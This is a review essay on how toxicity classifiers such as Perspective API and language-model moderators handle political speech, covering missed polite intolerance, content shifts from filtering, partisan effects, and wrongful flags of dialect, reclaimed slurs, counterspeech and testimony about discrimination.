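In the memes, models detected intolerance about as easily as incivility, and GPT-5.1 detected it more easily. This does not necessarily contradict the results for tweets, because most of the intolerant memes attacked people for their race, religion or gender, and five in six were also rude. A model could miss every civil but intolerant meme and still score reasonably well.

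The older label covered political intolerance poorly. Herrmann and colleagues identified 63 memes that denied the legitimacy of opposing political views or called for the elimination of political actors. Only 35% of these had the label "hateful", compared with 92% of the racist memes. A company might have good reasons to prioritize racism, but it should know that a model trained on this label gets little training in flagging political intolerance.

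Models trained only on the hateful label also flagged too few memes. Qwen2.5-VL missed 58% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. With the new labels, it missed 36% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of the tolerant ones. Part of this change may come from the switch from hateful to intolerant memes, but it suggests that separate labels can reduce missed attacks with a modest increase in false positives.

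### Rude dissent and courteous exclusion

A platform that uses a toxicity score to protect equal standing can wrongly remove rude but respectful dissent, like the policy sentence about housing, and wrongly publish politely worded exclusion, like the vote sentence about Muslims.

The MUPID results imply that of every 100 tweets Perspective API flagged, about 20 were intolerant, 70 were impolite but not intolerant, and 10 were neither. It missed 82 of every 100 intolerant tweets. At roughly these rates, a platform that wanted to remove only intolerance would take down four acceptable tweets for each intolerant one and leave most of the intolerant tweets up.

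Not all of the 70 impolite tweets were respectful dissent. MUPID's impolite category includes contempt for other users as well as swearing about politics. One example given to the crowd workers calls somebody a "rank imbecile" who needs a kicking, which is acceptable under few theories of civility. No one has counted how many of the flagged tweets were rude only about a law or policy.

Serious political debate can include offensive words. In one PBS segment, a teacher whose school had suffered a shooting a year earlier called the idea of arming teachers "the stupidest thing that I have ever heard" and explained that a gun in the classroom would not have helped. Hede and colleagues list this segment among those with offensive words, and they did not consider most of those segments uncivil overall. A rule against the word "stupidest" would remove the teacher's argument, even though the teacher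 was unusually well placed to make it.

Courteous exclusion is harder to detect than rudeness because it often uses ordinary political words. Pendzel and colleagues analyzed which single words helped a model recognize each category. The words for impoliteness were mostly ones like "stupid", "idiot" and "damn", which are rude almost anywhere, while those for intolerance were ones like "republicans", "liberals", "party" and "speech", which appear in any political conversation. Their preferred model, RoBERTa, misclassified 44% of intolerant tweets as neutral, compared with 27% of impolite tweets.

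With only the name of the group changed, the vote sentence becomes an ordinary suggestion about the rules of a club: "With great respect to our retired committee members, I think it would be wiser if they no longer voted." The proposal in the original would take away a basic right of citizenship from people because of their religion. To tell the two apart, a reader has to know what kind of vote is at stake and why the speaker wants to remove it. A classifier that relied on the word "Muslim" instead would also flag Muslims talking about their own lives.

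Lowering the threshold does not solve this. The courteous proposal about the vote would probably still score below many angry complaints about housing, so a site would have to remove those complaints to catch it. A site that uses a single rudeness score may therefore miss the proposal and also remove some of the complaints. Adjusting the threshold can't trade off these two errors as easily as it can trade off missed and wrongly flagged rude comments.

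### What Perspective API was built to do

In Jigsaw's defense, it designed Perspective API to help moderators find abusive comments, which is a different task from measuring the civility of political debate. A moderator needs the worst comments near the top of a list and has little reason to care whether a harmless comment scores 0.09 or 0.15, but a researcher comparing the average scores of two programmes may mistake that difference for a finding. Hede and colleagues also make this distinction. They note that earlier studies had validated the moderation tools only for online comments, and they direct their warning at social scientists who borrow the tools.

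This is a good defense against the results for news programmes and Congress. Hartmann and colleagues likewise partly blame researchers who ask about political incivility and then use the toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch. Jigsaw's identity-attack score, which Pendzel and colleagues left out of their comparison, might also have done better on religious or racial intolerance, though perhaps not on hostility between parties.

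However, Jigsaw's own researchers helped bring Perspective API into political science. *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Lucas Dixon and Nithum Thain of Jigsaw, used the tool to measure political incivility. People who admitted to being uncivil in online political discussions also tended to write social media posts that the classifier scored as uncivil. This is evidence that the scores can help distinguish ruder commenters from milder ones in the kind of writing the tool was made for. It does not show that the scores can rank news programmes or detect intolerance.

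The defense is also weaker for MUPID, a dataset of ordinary users' tweets about politics, which are much like the comments that moderators handle. On these tweets, Perspective API was fair at detecting rudeness and very poor at detecting intolerance. A news site that uses it to find abusive comments for moderators to review is using it as Jigsaw intended, but the moderators will need another way to find polite proposals to exclude people.

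## Which political content disappears when toxic posts are removed?

Removing rude posts can change what a debate is about, because people are ruder about some subjects than others. If tweets about police violence contain more swearing than tweets about farm subsidies, a rule against swearing will remove more of the discussion of police violence, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) measured this effect by simulating stricter moderation of political tweets.

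The researchers started from a random sample of American Twitter accounts that others had drawn in 2015, and collected about 400 million tweets posted from 2014 to early 2022. They identified political tweets using a model trained on hand-labeled examples, which had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.81, and randomly selected five million of them. They then scored each tweet with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed about 3% of the tweets, and a threshold of 0.5 removed about 10%. Many users had written at least one tweet that scored above 0.8, so a filter at that level would affect more than a small fringe.

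### How to measure a change in content

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The researchers used BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, to turn each tweet into 768 numbers, which we can treat as its position in a 768-dimensional space. Tweets with similar meanings are close together. "The council has raised rents again" would be near "Rents are going up, thanks to city hall" and far from a tweet about vaccines. The five million tweets form a cloud of points, and a filter that changes the mix of content changes the cloud's center or shape.

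To compare the clouds before and after removal, the researchers used the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It starts from their overlap,

BC = ∫ √(p(x) × q(x)) dx,

where p and q are the two distributions. BC is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The distance is −ln(BC), so it is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the overlap shrinks. For normal distributions, which have the familiar bell shape, Kashyap (2016), in *The Perfect Marriage and Much More*, gives the standard formula:

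D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[ det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ], with Σ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂) ÷ 2.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions before and after removal. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables of variances and covariances, which describe how widely the tweets spread in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The determinant, det, condenses each table into one number for the overall spread. The first term therefore measures how far the center has moved, and the second how much the spread has changed. (Habibi and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm. This must be a misprint, because two identical distributions would then be 0.5 apart, while the curves in their charts start at zero.)

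Suppose that tweets had only one dimension, and that removal left the mean unchanged but reduced the variance from 1 to 0.8. The first term is then zero. The average variance is 0.9, and the square root of 1 × 0.8 is 0.894. Their ratio is about 1.0062, which has a natural logarithm of 0.0062. The distance is half of that, 0.0031, and the overlap is still 0.997. Something like this could happen if a filter deleted the angriest tweets both for and against a policy, narrowing the range of opinions without changing the average.

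The overlaps of independent dimensions multiply, so their distances add. If 23 of the 768 dimensions had the same loss of variance and the others did not change, the distance would be about 0.07.

### What a threshold of 0.8 removes

Deleting tweets at random left the distance at about zero, but deleting toxic tweets increased it, and it rose further as the threshold was lowered.

To judge the size of the shift, the researchers used software to group similar tweets into 67 topics, then measured how much the content changed when they deleted whole topics. Removing all tweets that scored above 0.8 for toxicity changed the content about as much as removing four topics chosen at random. The four topics contained about 6% of all tweets, twice as many as the filter removed, so each tweet the filter removed changed the content more on average. The filter's shift was about a fifth of the shift from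 deleting the same number of the most unusual tweets, which is roughly the largest possible.

Habibi and colleagues write that the distance was about 0.7 for both the filter and the four topics. They seem to have meant 0.07, because the scale on their chart of topic removals ends at 0.10. This doesn't affect the comparison between the filter and the topics.

Even 0.07 is too high to be the true distance. When a filter removes 3% of the tweets, the other 97% stay where they were, so the overlap cannot fall below √0.97, or 0.985, and the distance cannot exceed 0.015. The formula gives a larger number because it compares two normal distributions with the same means and variances as the data, and a few extreme tweets can greatly change those means and variances. A statistical test on 50,000 tweets found no departure from a normal distribution, but the data cannot be exactly normal both before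 and after removal. The comparisons between different kinds of removal are therefore more informative than the distance.

No topic vanished, despite the comparison with four topics. Even in the topic that lost the largest share, insults against political figures, only about a tenth of the tweets scored above 0.8 for toxicity. Racism and Donald Trump lost the next largest shares. The police, protests, impeachment and Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people, were also among the twenty most affected topics. The results were almost the same when the researchers left out the insults topic.

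The racism topic is built around words such as "racists", "NAACP" (the civil rights organization) and "supremacist", so it probably contains accusations of racism as well as racist abuse. Removing accusations is very different from removing abuse, particularly for people who want to report what has happened to them, but a count by topic cannot separate the two.

About 96% of the shift came from lost variance and 4% from a change in the mean. Unusual tweets disappeared, with little effect on the average tweet. Habibi and colleagues consider this harmful to the plurality of debate, because unusual tweets express positions that people seldom voice online. That is plausible, though slurs or spelling may also make a tweet unusual.

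The result is fairly robust. It held for three other embedding models, for Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool in place of Perspective API, for German and Italian tweets, and when the researchers gave more weight to tweets with many retweets. However, a more common measure, the average similarity between pairs of tweets, barely changed when they removed the toxic ones. They explain that removing such a small share of tweets has little effect on an average over all pairs. This is a good reason to prefer their measure for detecting small changes, but it also confirms that the change was small compared with the content that remained.

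### Rude words or political views?

Few people would mind the shift in content if a filter removed only rude words. Habibi and colleagues tested in two ways whether the shift is limited to those words.

In the rewriting test, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, rewrote every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Its instructions were to make each tweet less toxic with as few changes as possible and to preserve its content, style and tone. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the tweets with these milder versions shifted the content less than deleting them did. If the shift from deletion had come only from losing rude words, the two shifts would have been the same, so the deleted tweets must have contained something besides rudeness.

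Rewriting had the greatest advantage over deletion at low thresholds. Tweets with the highest scores often contained little but insults, and rewriting them changed the content about as much as deleting them. At a threshold of 0.8, deletion shifted a topic's content at most about 1.6 times as much as rewriting did, and the advantage of rewriting was smallest for topics where toxic language was most common. Rewriting distorted the discussion of racism and the police particularly badly, but hardly affected education or voting. It therefore helped least with some of the topics that deletion distorted most.

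In the projection test, the researchers removed toxicity from the embeddings. They compared the embedding of each highly toxic tweet with that of its rewritten version and found the ten directions that best captured the differences. They then removed those directions from the embedding space, so that a rude tweet and a polite one with the same content should have about the same position. Deleting toxic tweets still caused a substantial shift, though a somewhat smaller one.

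The projection test depends on the quality of the rewrites, which define the ten directions, but a version that used only the toxicity scores gave similar results. Together, the tests are good evidence that a filter removes more than rude words. The other content it removes may include hateful claims as well as political views worth hearing.

### Five sample rewrites

Habibi and colleagues say that GPT-4o-mini generally kept the main message of a tweet. Their best evidence is an average similarity of 0.97 between the original and rewritten versions, where 1 means identical. But any two tweets in their sample had an average similarity of about 0.7, which makes 0.97 less impressive. The five examples they print give more reason for doubt.

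| Original tweet | Score | Rewritten version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene attack on the 60 million "so-called Americans" who voted for something "racist" and "hateful" | 0.96 | replaces the obscenity with "I strongly disagree with you" | anger gone, "so-called Americans" kept |
| Mock thanks to the Auschwitz Museum for its "hospitality" towards Jews, with an obscene insult to Jews | 0.89 | keeps the thanks and a hashtag about Hitler, and adds "I have strong feelings about this topic" | antisemitism kept |
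| Obscene abuse of the Mexican government for ruining a beautiful country | 0.99 | "really dislike" the government, which is making "poor choices" | complaint kept, but much weaker |
| Claim that Muhammad was a pedophile, rapist and murderer | 0.91 | he "has been described in various ways" | claim gone |
| Suggestion to put gay people, Black people, Mexicans and others on an island together | 0.57 | same suggestion, with politer names for the groups | exclusion kept |

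Only the tweet about the Mexican government was rewritten roughly as intended. A reader still learns that the writer thinks the government is ruining the country, but not how furious he is. In the attack on voters, the model removed the obscenity but left "so-called Americans", the one phrase that questions whether these people belong to the country. "I strongly disagree with you" also differs in meaning from the original. If Srinivasan is right that anger can be an apt response to injustice, the rewrite has removed part of what the writer wanted to communicate.

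The tweets about Auschwitz and the island are worse. Both remain intolerant, and both have become more polite, which is the combination Papacharissi found more alarming than swearing. A more capable model would write better sentences, but the instructions themselves are part of the problem, because a model that must preserve a tweet's content must also preserve its intolerance. (Whether platforms should rewrite posts at all is a separate question.)

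Simple removal has the same weakness when applied to the original scores. At a threshold of 0.8, a site would delete the rant about a government but publish the suggestion about the island, which scored only 0.57. These five examples are illustrations the researchers chose, so they don't show how often this happens.

No one posted the rewritten tweets either. The researchers used statistical models to predict that they would get slightly more likes and retweets than the originals.

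### What the simulation leaves out

Twitter had already moderated these tweets. It explicitly banned hateful conduct in 2015, and about 13% of the accounts in the original sample were no longer active by 2022. Twitter may have suspended some of them. The results therefore show only what additional filtering would remove beyond what Twitter's own moderation had already removed.

The simulation also assumes that nobody changes their behavior. People who had kept silent for fear of abuse might begin to post, and rude users might express the same views more mildly. Both reactions would restore some of the lost content. The browser-extension experiment provides some evidence for the second, since participants' own posts became less toxic once they saw fewer toxic posts. But people whose posts keep disappearing might stop discussing politics altogether, which would make the loss larger than in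 the simulation.

The most important limit of the distance is that it doesn't show which content deserves to stay. A filter that deleted racist abuse and one that deleted complaints about racist abuse could produce the same number. Habibi and colleagues regard this neutrality as an advantage, and accept that some posts are beyond saving. They also argue that platforms tend to neglect what they don't measure, so a company that tracks only toxicity will pay too little attention to what it loses by removing toxic posts. This is a good argument for calculating the distance as a warning sign, but somebody would still have to read a sample of the deleted posts to find out whether the warning was justified.

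### Does removal fall more on one party?

A change in the distance also doesn't show whether the deleted tweets came mainly from one side. In the United States, this question is a partisan dispute. Trump administration officials have accused platforms of systematically censoring political speech, and in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples (Macpherson, 2025, *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*).

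In *F*** You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) examined 261,501 posts on X (formerly Twitter) from the 2024 presidential election and their 2.4 million direct replies. They used GPT-4o-mini to infer which party a post or user favored, and Perspective API to score toxicity. Republican posts had a median score of 0.144 and Democratic ones 0.129. With so many posts the difference was statistically significant, but it was tiny. A randomly chosen Republican post scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 50.7% of the time.

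The difference between opponents' and supporters' replies was larger. Under Republican posts, the median score was 0.263 for Democrats' replies and 0.164 for Republicans' replies. Under Democratic posts, it was 0.237 for Republicans' replies and 0.156 for Democrats' replies. People on both sides were therefore ruder to the other side, much as Rossini found more incivility where people disagreed.

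These medians are far below any usual threshold, so removal depends on the few posts with very high scores. If the same pattern holds among those posts, a filter would remove a larger share of the arguments between the parties than of the conversations within them. It would also remove more posts by Republicans, because they wrote 756,671 replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote 205,607 to Republican ones. If a filter removed 5% of each, Republicans would lose about 37,800 replies and Democrats about 10,300.

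*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) classified 21.4% of right-leaning election posts as toxic, compared with 18.9% of left-leaning posts and only 4.0% of neutral ones. A filter based on these labels would therefore reduce the share of partisan posts much more than it would change the balance between left and right. That might make the debate calmer, but it would also remove posts that take sides, which is a large part of what citizens do in an election.

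Which party's politicians are more often uncivil depends on the platform. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy*, a study of state legislators in 2020 and 2021, found that Democrats had a higher rate of uncivil posts on Twitter, while Republicans had a higher rate on Facebook in almost every state. The Facebook result is based on only 277 uncivil posts. Democrats in the sample also tweeted about twice as much per person as Republicans, which helps explain why a larger share of Democrats had written at least one uncivil tweet.

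*Rage on the Record* (2026) examines anger rather than toxicity in more than 2.2 million official tweets by members of Congress. Dolan (2026) reports in *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* that Democrats were mainly responsible for the increase in angry language. Annelise Russell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the difference between the parties was not huge and that Democrats had plenty to be angry about over the past decade.

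Which party holds the presidency may also affect what gets removed. *Affective Representation in Congress* (2026) argues that lawmakers match their emotional tone to the feelings of their party's voters, which depend heavily on whether the party controls the White House. If so, a filter that reacts to anger could remove more of the opposition party's posts. This bias would be worrying in a democracy, even though the disadvantaged party would change with the presidency. However, a politician can be angry without being toxic.

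### Unequal behavior and unequal error

A filter can remove more posts from one party's supporters because of unequal behavior or unequal error. Suppose supporters of parties A and B write 1,000 posts each, and a site removes 60 of A's and 30 of B's. The behavior was unequal if 60 of A's posts and 30 of B's broke the rules and the filter removed exactly those. The error was unequal if 30 posts from each party broke the rules and the filter also removed 30 harmless posts by A's supporters. The totals are the same in both cases, so only a check of the removed posts can distinguish them.

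Macpherson, who reviewed eight years of research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, attributes most of the difference in moderation between conservatives and liberals to behavior. In a 2020 study of YouTube, comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but the gap vanished when the researchers compared videos and comments that were alike in other respects, such as extreme content, misinformation and the share of dislikes. In another study, users who seemed to favor Trump were more likely to be suspended, but they had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality.

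This is good evidence against the claim that a difference in removals proves bias. It is weaker evidence that toxicity filters are fair, because much of it concerns misinformation, and dislikes may depend on viewers' politics. A rule against swearing may also affect one party more even when it is applied without errors, and still be the wrong rule for a site that wants to protect equal standing.

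*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) shows how unequal error could arise. It tested how well language models detected hate speech when told to take on left-wing or right-wing personas. With a left-wing persona, the small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged more hate speech, whichever side was the target. Two larger models were more sensitive to hate against the left with a left-wing persona, and to hate against the right with a right-wing one. Platforms don't normally assign their filters a political persona, so the study shows only that a political standpoint can affect a model's judgements, not that the filters in use have one.

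In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled comments on news about LGBTQ people as positive or negative towards LGBTQ people. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than with Republicans, and models trained on each group's labels reproduced this pattern. GPT-4o-mini and two other models that weren't trained on these labels also seemed to agree more with Democrats and independents.

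A Republican might call this a bias in the models, while a Democrat might reply that the models detected hostility that Republicans overlooked. Counting the models' errors cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which labels are correct. Moderators who want to protect people's equal standing would have to ask whether a comment denies someone that standing, whichever party objects.

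For Perspective API in particular, none of these studies compares how often it wrongly flags harmless posts from each party.

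## Whose speech is wrongly flagged?

Researchers have often compared wrongful flags for racial and sexual minorities, but rarely for political parties. Many conclude that toxicity classifiers silence marginalized people, a serious charge against a tool that Jigsaw built partly to protect those people.

The charge combines several kinds of error. A classifier may react to a writer's dialect, to a slur that members of a group use among themselves, to hateful words that someone repeats in order to condemn them, or to a person's account of discrimination. Errors over dialect and reclaimed slurs affect speech by members of a group. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns hateful speech, is usually speech about a group, and anybody can write it. Testing a classifier on speech by a group tells us little about its errors on speech about that group. If a classifier gives a high score to every sentence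 containing "gay", the error affects a straight woman who argues for gay marriage but not a gay man who writes only about fishing quotas.

### African American English

The best-known figures on dialect come from a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. According to a Vox report quoted in Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech*, leading models for detecting hate speech were about 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets as offensive or hateful when African Americans had written them, and 2.2 times as likely to flag tweets in African American English. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) reports the same tendency in Perspective API.

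Researchers at Cornell University found a similar result in the same year. They trained a separate model on each of five datasets of abusive tweets, then ran the models on more than 59 million other tweets. Colorlines reported that the models flagged tweets at higher rates when the tweets seemed to come from Black users, in some cases more than twice as often. Using five datasets makes it less likely that one badly labeled collection explains the gap.

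Some flagged posts were plainly friendly. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes a filter based on Perspective API in Gobo, a tool for filtering social media feeds. The filter rated one post "very rude" although the writer had used "queen" to celebrate women, as speakers of the writer's dialect often do. It gave the same rating to a post that congratulated a female friend on making money and encouraged her to keep going.

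The ratios compare how often the models flagged each group's tweets, not how often those flags were wrong. A gap could therefore mean that the models made more mistakes on one group's tweets, that the group posted more tweets that warranted a flag, or both. The friendly posts show that some flags were mistaken, but two examples are too few to show what share were. The Cornell researchers also had to estimate who was Black, since Twitter doesn't record its users' race.

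Part of the gap came from the people who labeled the tweets. When raters knew more about the author, they were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive, and the measured bias against tweets in Black speech fell by 11%, according to Mozilla. This supports the objection that the software merely copied its raters, but users' harmless posts disappear either way. The reduction is also modest, and a platform seeking it would have to tell raters who wrote each post, or guess.

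These figures are for models from 2019, and Jigsaw has retrained Perspective API since then. They are good evidence that the problem existed, but not a reliable measure of its present size.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur against them as a term of pride or affection. In 2021, Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes used tweets by drag queens and white supremacists to show how Perspective API handled such language. Their paper includes ten harmless posts that the API flagged and ten politely worded hateful posts that it missed.

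*Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* describes a later test of the major toxicity models on these examples. The models had improved somewhat, but the examples were still difficult for them. A language model with a prompt based on a scholarly definition of hate speech got 70 to 80% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The original researchers had picked the examples because Perspective API misjudged them, so the results show that the errors persist but not how common they are.

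A more controlled test changes only the spelling of a slur. Chance and Chang, in *Re-imagining Virtual Communities*, collected 1,695 tweets from 2024 that contained the n-word, either in full or with an asterisk in place of a vowel. They ran the tweets through the classifier Detoxify and then swapped the two spellings. Replacing the full spelling with the asterisked one lowered the score for identity attacks by 30.7% on average.

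Writing the word with an asterisk doesn't make a friendly tweet friendlier, so the classifier was evidently relying on the word itself. Black users who know this can keep their posts up by misspelling the word, but racists can use the same misspelling to avoid the filter.

Even if a platform interpreted every tweet correctly, it would still have to decide which uses of the word to allow. Chance and Chang also surveyed 12 Black Twitter users. Eleven thought members of the group should be free to use the word, and ten thought outsiders never should. Five did not use it themselves. They also disagreed about whether it belongs to Black Americans or to everyone of African descent. Twelve people cannot represent a community, but their disagreement shows that it has no single rule for a classifier to learn.

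A year later, the same two researchers tested newer systems in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026). They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs: the n-word, a slur against gay men ("the f-word") and one against women ("the b-word"). At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. They compared these judgements with those of Perspective API, four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation.

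None of the systems agreed well with the community. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored between −0.10 and 0.30 for the three slurs together. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only two systems were right more often, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions.

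WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged all the posts containing reclaimed slurs as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so the test was a poor match for it, but a platform that used it on posts would get the same result. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 flagged many friendly uses of reclaimed slurs as hate. This is harder to excuse, because the model's written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people, which these posts do not do.

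Adding definitions improved four of the systems and made two worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most: its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this to the model giving lower scores in general, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse. That may be slightly too harsh, because its scores fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but only 0.06 for derogatory ones.

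The test was also hard because the community members judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, which a system that sees only the text cannot know. The models included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are well behind the best current models. The results show that replacing Perspective API with a language model does not by itself solve the problem, but they don't measure how a leading model of late 2026 would do.

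### Counterspeech that quotes hate

In the bus sentence, the speaker reports that a man said Black people are animals. Philosophers would say the man used these words and the speaker only mentioned them. A classifier that can't distinguish use from mention will treat the speaker's report as if it were the man's racist remark.

HateCheck, a set of tests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, checks how classifiers handle counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, negation and other difficult cases. VentureBeat reported that Perspective API did particularly badly on posts that denounced hate by quoting it or referring to it directly. It still had fewer problems than the academic models tested. It sometimes flagged too much speech about particular groups, but Röttger and colleagues found no systematic bias against any of them. HateCheck did not cover dialects, so this finding does not contradict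 the 2019 studies.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured the error with pairs of texts, each containing a hateful text and an expert's reply to it. One reply, for example, traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes. The replies tended to repeat a few words of the original, so a system that looked mainly for hateful phrases would flag both.

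| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, told to separate use from mention | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The newer the system, the fewer errors of either kind it made, although the margins of error are wide (about 8 percentage points either way for Perspective API's false positives). For the last row, the researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason step by step. This cut its false positives by more than four-fifths, while it missed only slightly more hate speech. The result is the strongest evidence in this field that developers can reduce wrongful flags without giving up much protection.

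Without the extra instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of counterspeech about Jews and 9% of counterspeech about people of color, but only about 1% of counterspeech about women or migrants. Gligorić and colleagues blame a reliance on identity terms, which also made early classifiers score the word "gay" as toxic.

Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without, even though quotation marks signal that the words are someone else's. The researchers suggest that people use exact quotations for more severe language. The 29% is consistent with two errors in just seven replies, so the difference may be due to chance. A larger sample of replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, with rates of 25% with quotation marks and 10% without.

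Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, and most ordinary replies are probably angrier and less tidy. A classifier that correctly allows a measured correction may still flag a reply that swears at the racist. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that exempting counterspeech is risky, because people can use it to harass opponents or can disguise their own hatred as a quotation. Someone who puts "Some people say" before every slur should not escape moderation, but they will be hard to catch with a filter that checks only one post at a time.

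### Testimony about discrimination

The bus sentence is also testimony, because the speaker is telling others about an encounter with racism. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how social media companies sometimes also blocked conversations about racism as they took a harder line on racist posts. People called the risk of suspension "Facebooking while Black". Anecdotes like these cannot show whether posts about racism are wrongly blocked more often than other complaints, since platforms make mistakes with all kinds of posts.

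In the Stanford dissertation *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) used millions of posts from a platform where neighbors talk to each other to compare posts describing racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. As an invented example, one woman writes that somebody stole her parcel, and another writes that a neighbor accused her of stealing parcels because she is Black. If moderation responded only to unhappiness, it would treat the two posts alike. Lee found that both algorithms and human users were more likely to censor the posts about discrimination.

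The 2024 version of this research covers five widely used moderation algorithms from major online companies, including the latest language models of the time. All five disproportionately flagged the accounts of discrimination as toxic, so the problem was not limited to Perspective API or older classifiers.

The two kinds of post differ in their wording, which probably explains much of the gap. Accounts of racism are more likely to name a race or repeat an insult, and some may insult the neighbor in return. But this does little to justify the gap, because people cannot describe racial abuse without mentioning race, and they often need to repeat what was said. A rule that makes it riskier to report racism than to report a stolen parcel burdens one group's complaints more than other people's, even if nobody intended it.

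Human users, like the software, tended to flag posts describing discrimination, which makes the problem harder to solve. If a platform switched off its classifier and relied on user reports, those posts would still be removed more often. Pradel and colleagues similarly found that people's demand for moderation depends on which group is under attack.

The researchers then found in an experiment that Black Americans who merely saw the suppression happen to somebody else came to think worse of the community and of their own place in it. In the dissertation, Lee likewise found that onlookers felt more alienated from both the community and the platform. Each removal may have many onlookers, so counting only the people whose posts were deleted understates the damage. However, the experiment measured how people felt, not whether they left.

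This result complicates the usual defense of filtering, because wrongly removing a comment may also push people out. A platform that counts only the readers driven away by abuse will miss any who leave because of moderation.

As a remedy, the researchers reworded the guidelines that tell users what to report. The new version made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of discrimination. That matters because Democrats and Republicans usually disagree about moderation, and a remedy that persuaded only one side would do little in a politically mixed neighborhood. Rewording guidelines also costs almost nothing. But it acts on the people who flag posts, not on the software. Giving language models new definitions of reclaimed slurs has had mixed results, which suggests that better wording alone will not reliably correct the software.

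### Hate that the same filters miss

The groups whose posts are wrongly flagged by classifiers are often those that most need protection from abuse. Raising the threshold for flagging to spare their posts would therefore expose them to more abuse.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in five commercial services. (David Hartmann also led the later review of Perspective API.) The researchers sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful. For Perspective API and Amazon Comprehend, two of the better services, the errors depended heavily on the kind of text.

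| Dataset | Kind of hate speech | Perspective API: harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Amazon: harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | explicit, longer texts | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain | explicit, short texts | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| SBIC | implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen | implicit, partly machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

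Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, which convey contempt without slurs. One claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. Like the vote sentence, it denies equality in calm language. Perspective API scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

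"Harmless" in the table means only that a text was not hateful. Some of the false positives may have been rude, in which case Perspective API was working as Jigsaw intended. But rudeness doesn't explain all the services' errors. Among 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, of which 200 were hateful, Google's Natural Language API labeled 385 as toxic. Even if those included every hateful text, it also flagged 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

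Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all five services missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people, and too often flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. The same group can therefore suffer from both errors. A filter may remove a joke a gay man made with friends but leave up a polite post arguing that gay men should not be allowed to teach.

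How much protection a group gets also depends on which product a site buys. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective API, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they often disagreed about identical hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. The disagreements were larger for some groups than others. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators were poor at detecting subtle racial and gender bias, and recommended developing such tools with the communities they affect.

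The choice of human judges also matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) uses judgments from 16,221 Americans to argue that groups underrepresented among the people whose views shape moderation get less protection from what they perceive as toxic. Adding raters from these groups might catch more abuse, but it would not necessarily prevent more testimony from being wrongly flagged, since someone who recognizes an insult quickly may also want it removed when a witness quotes it.

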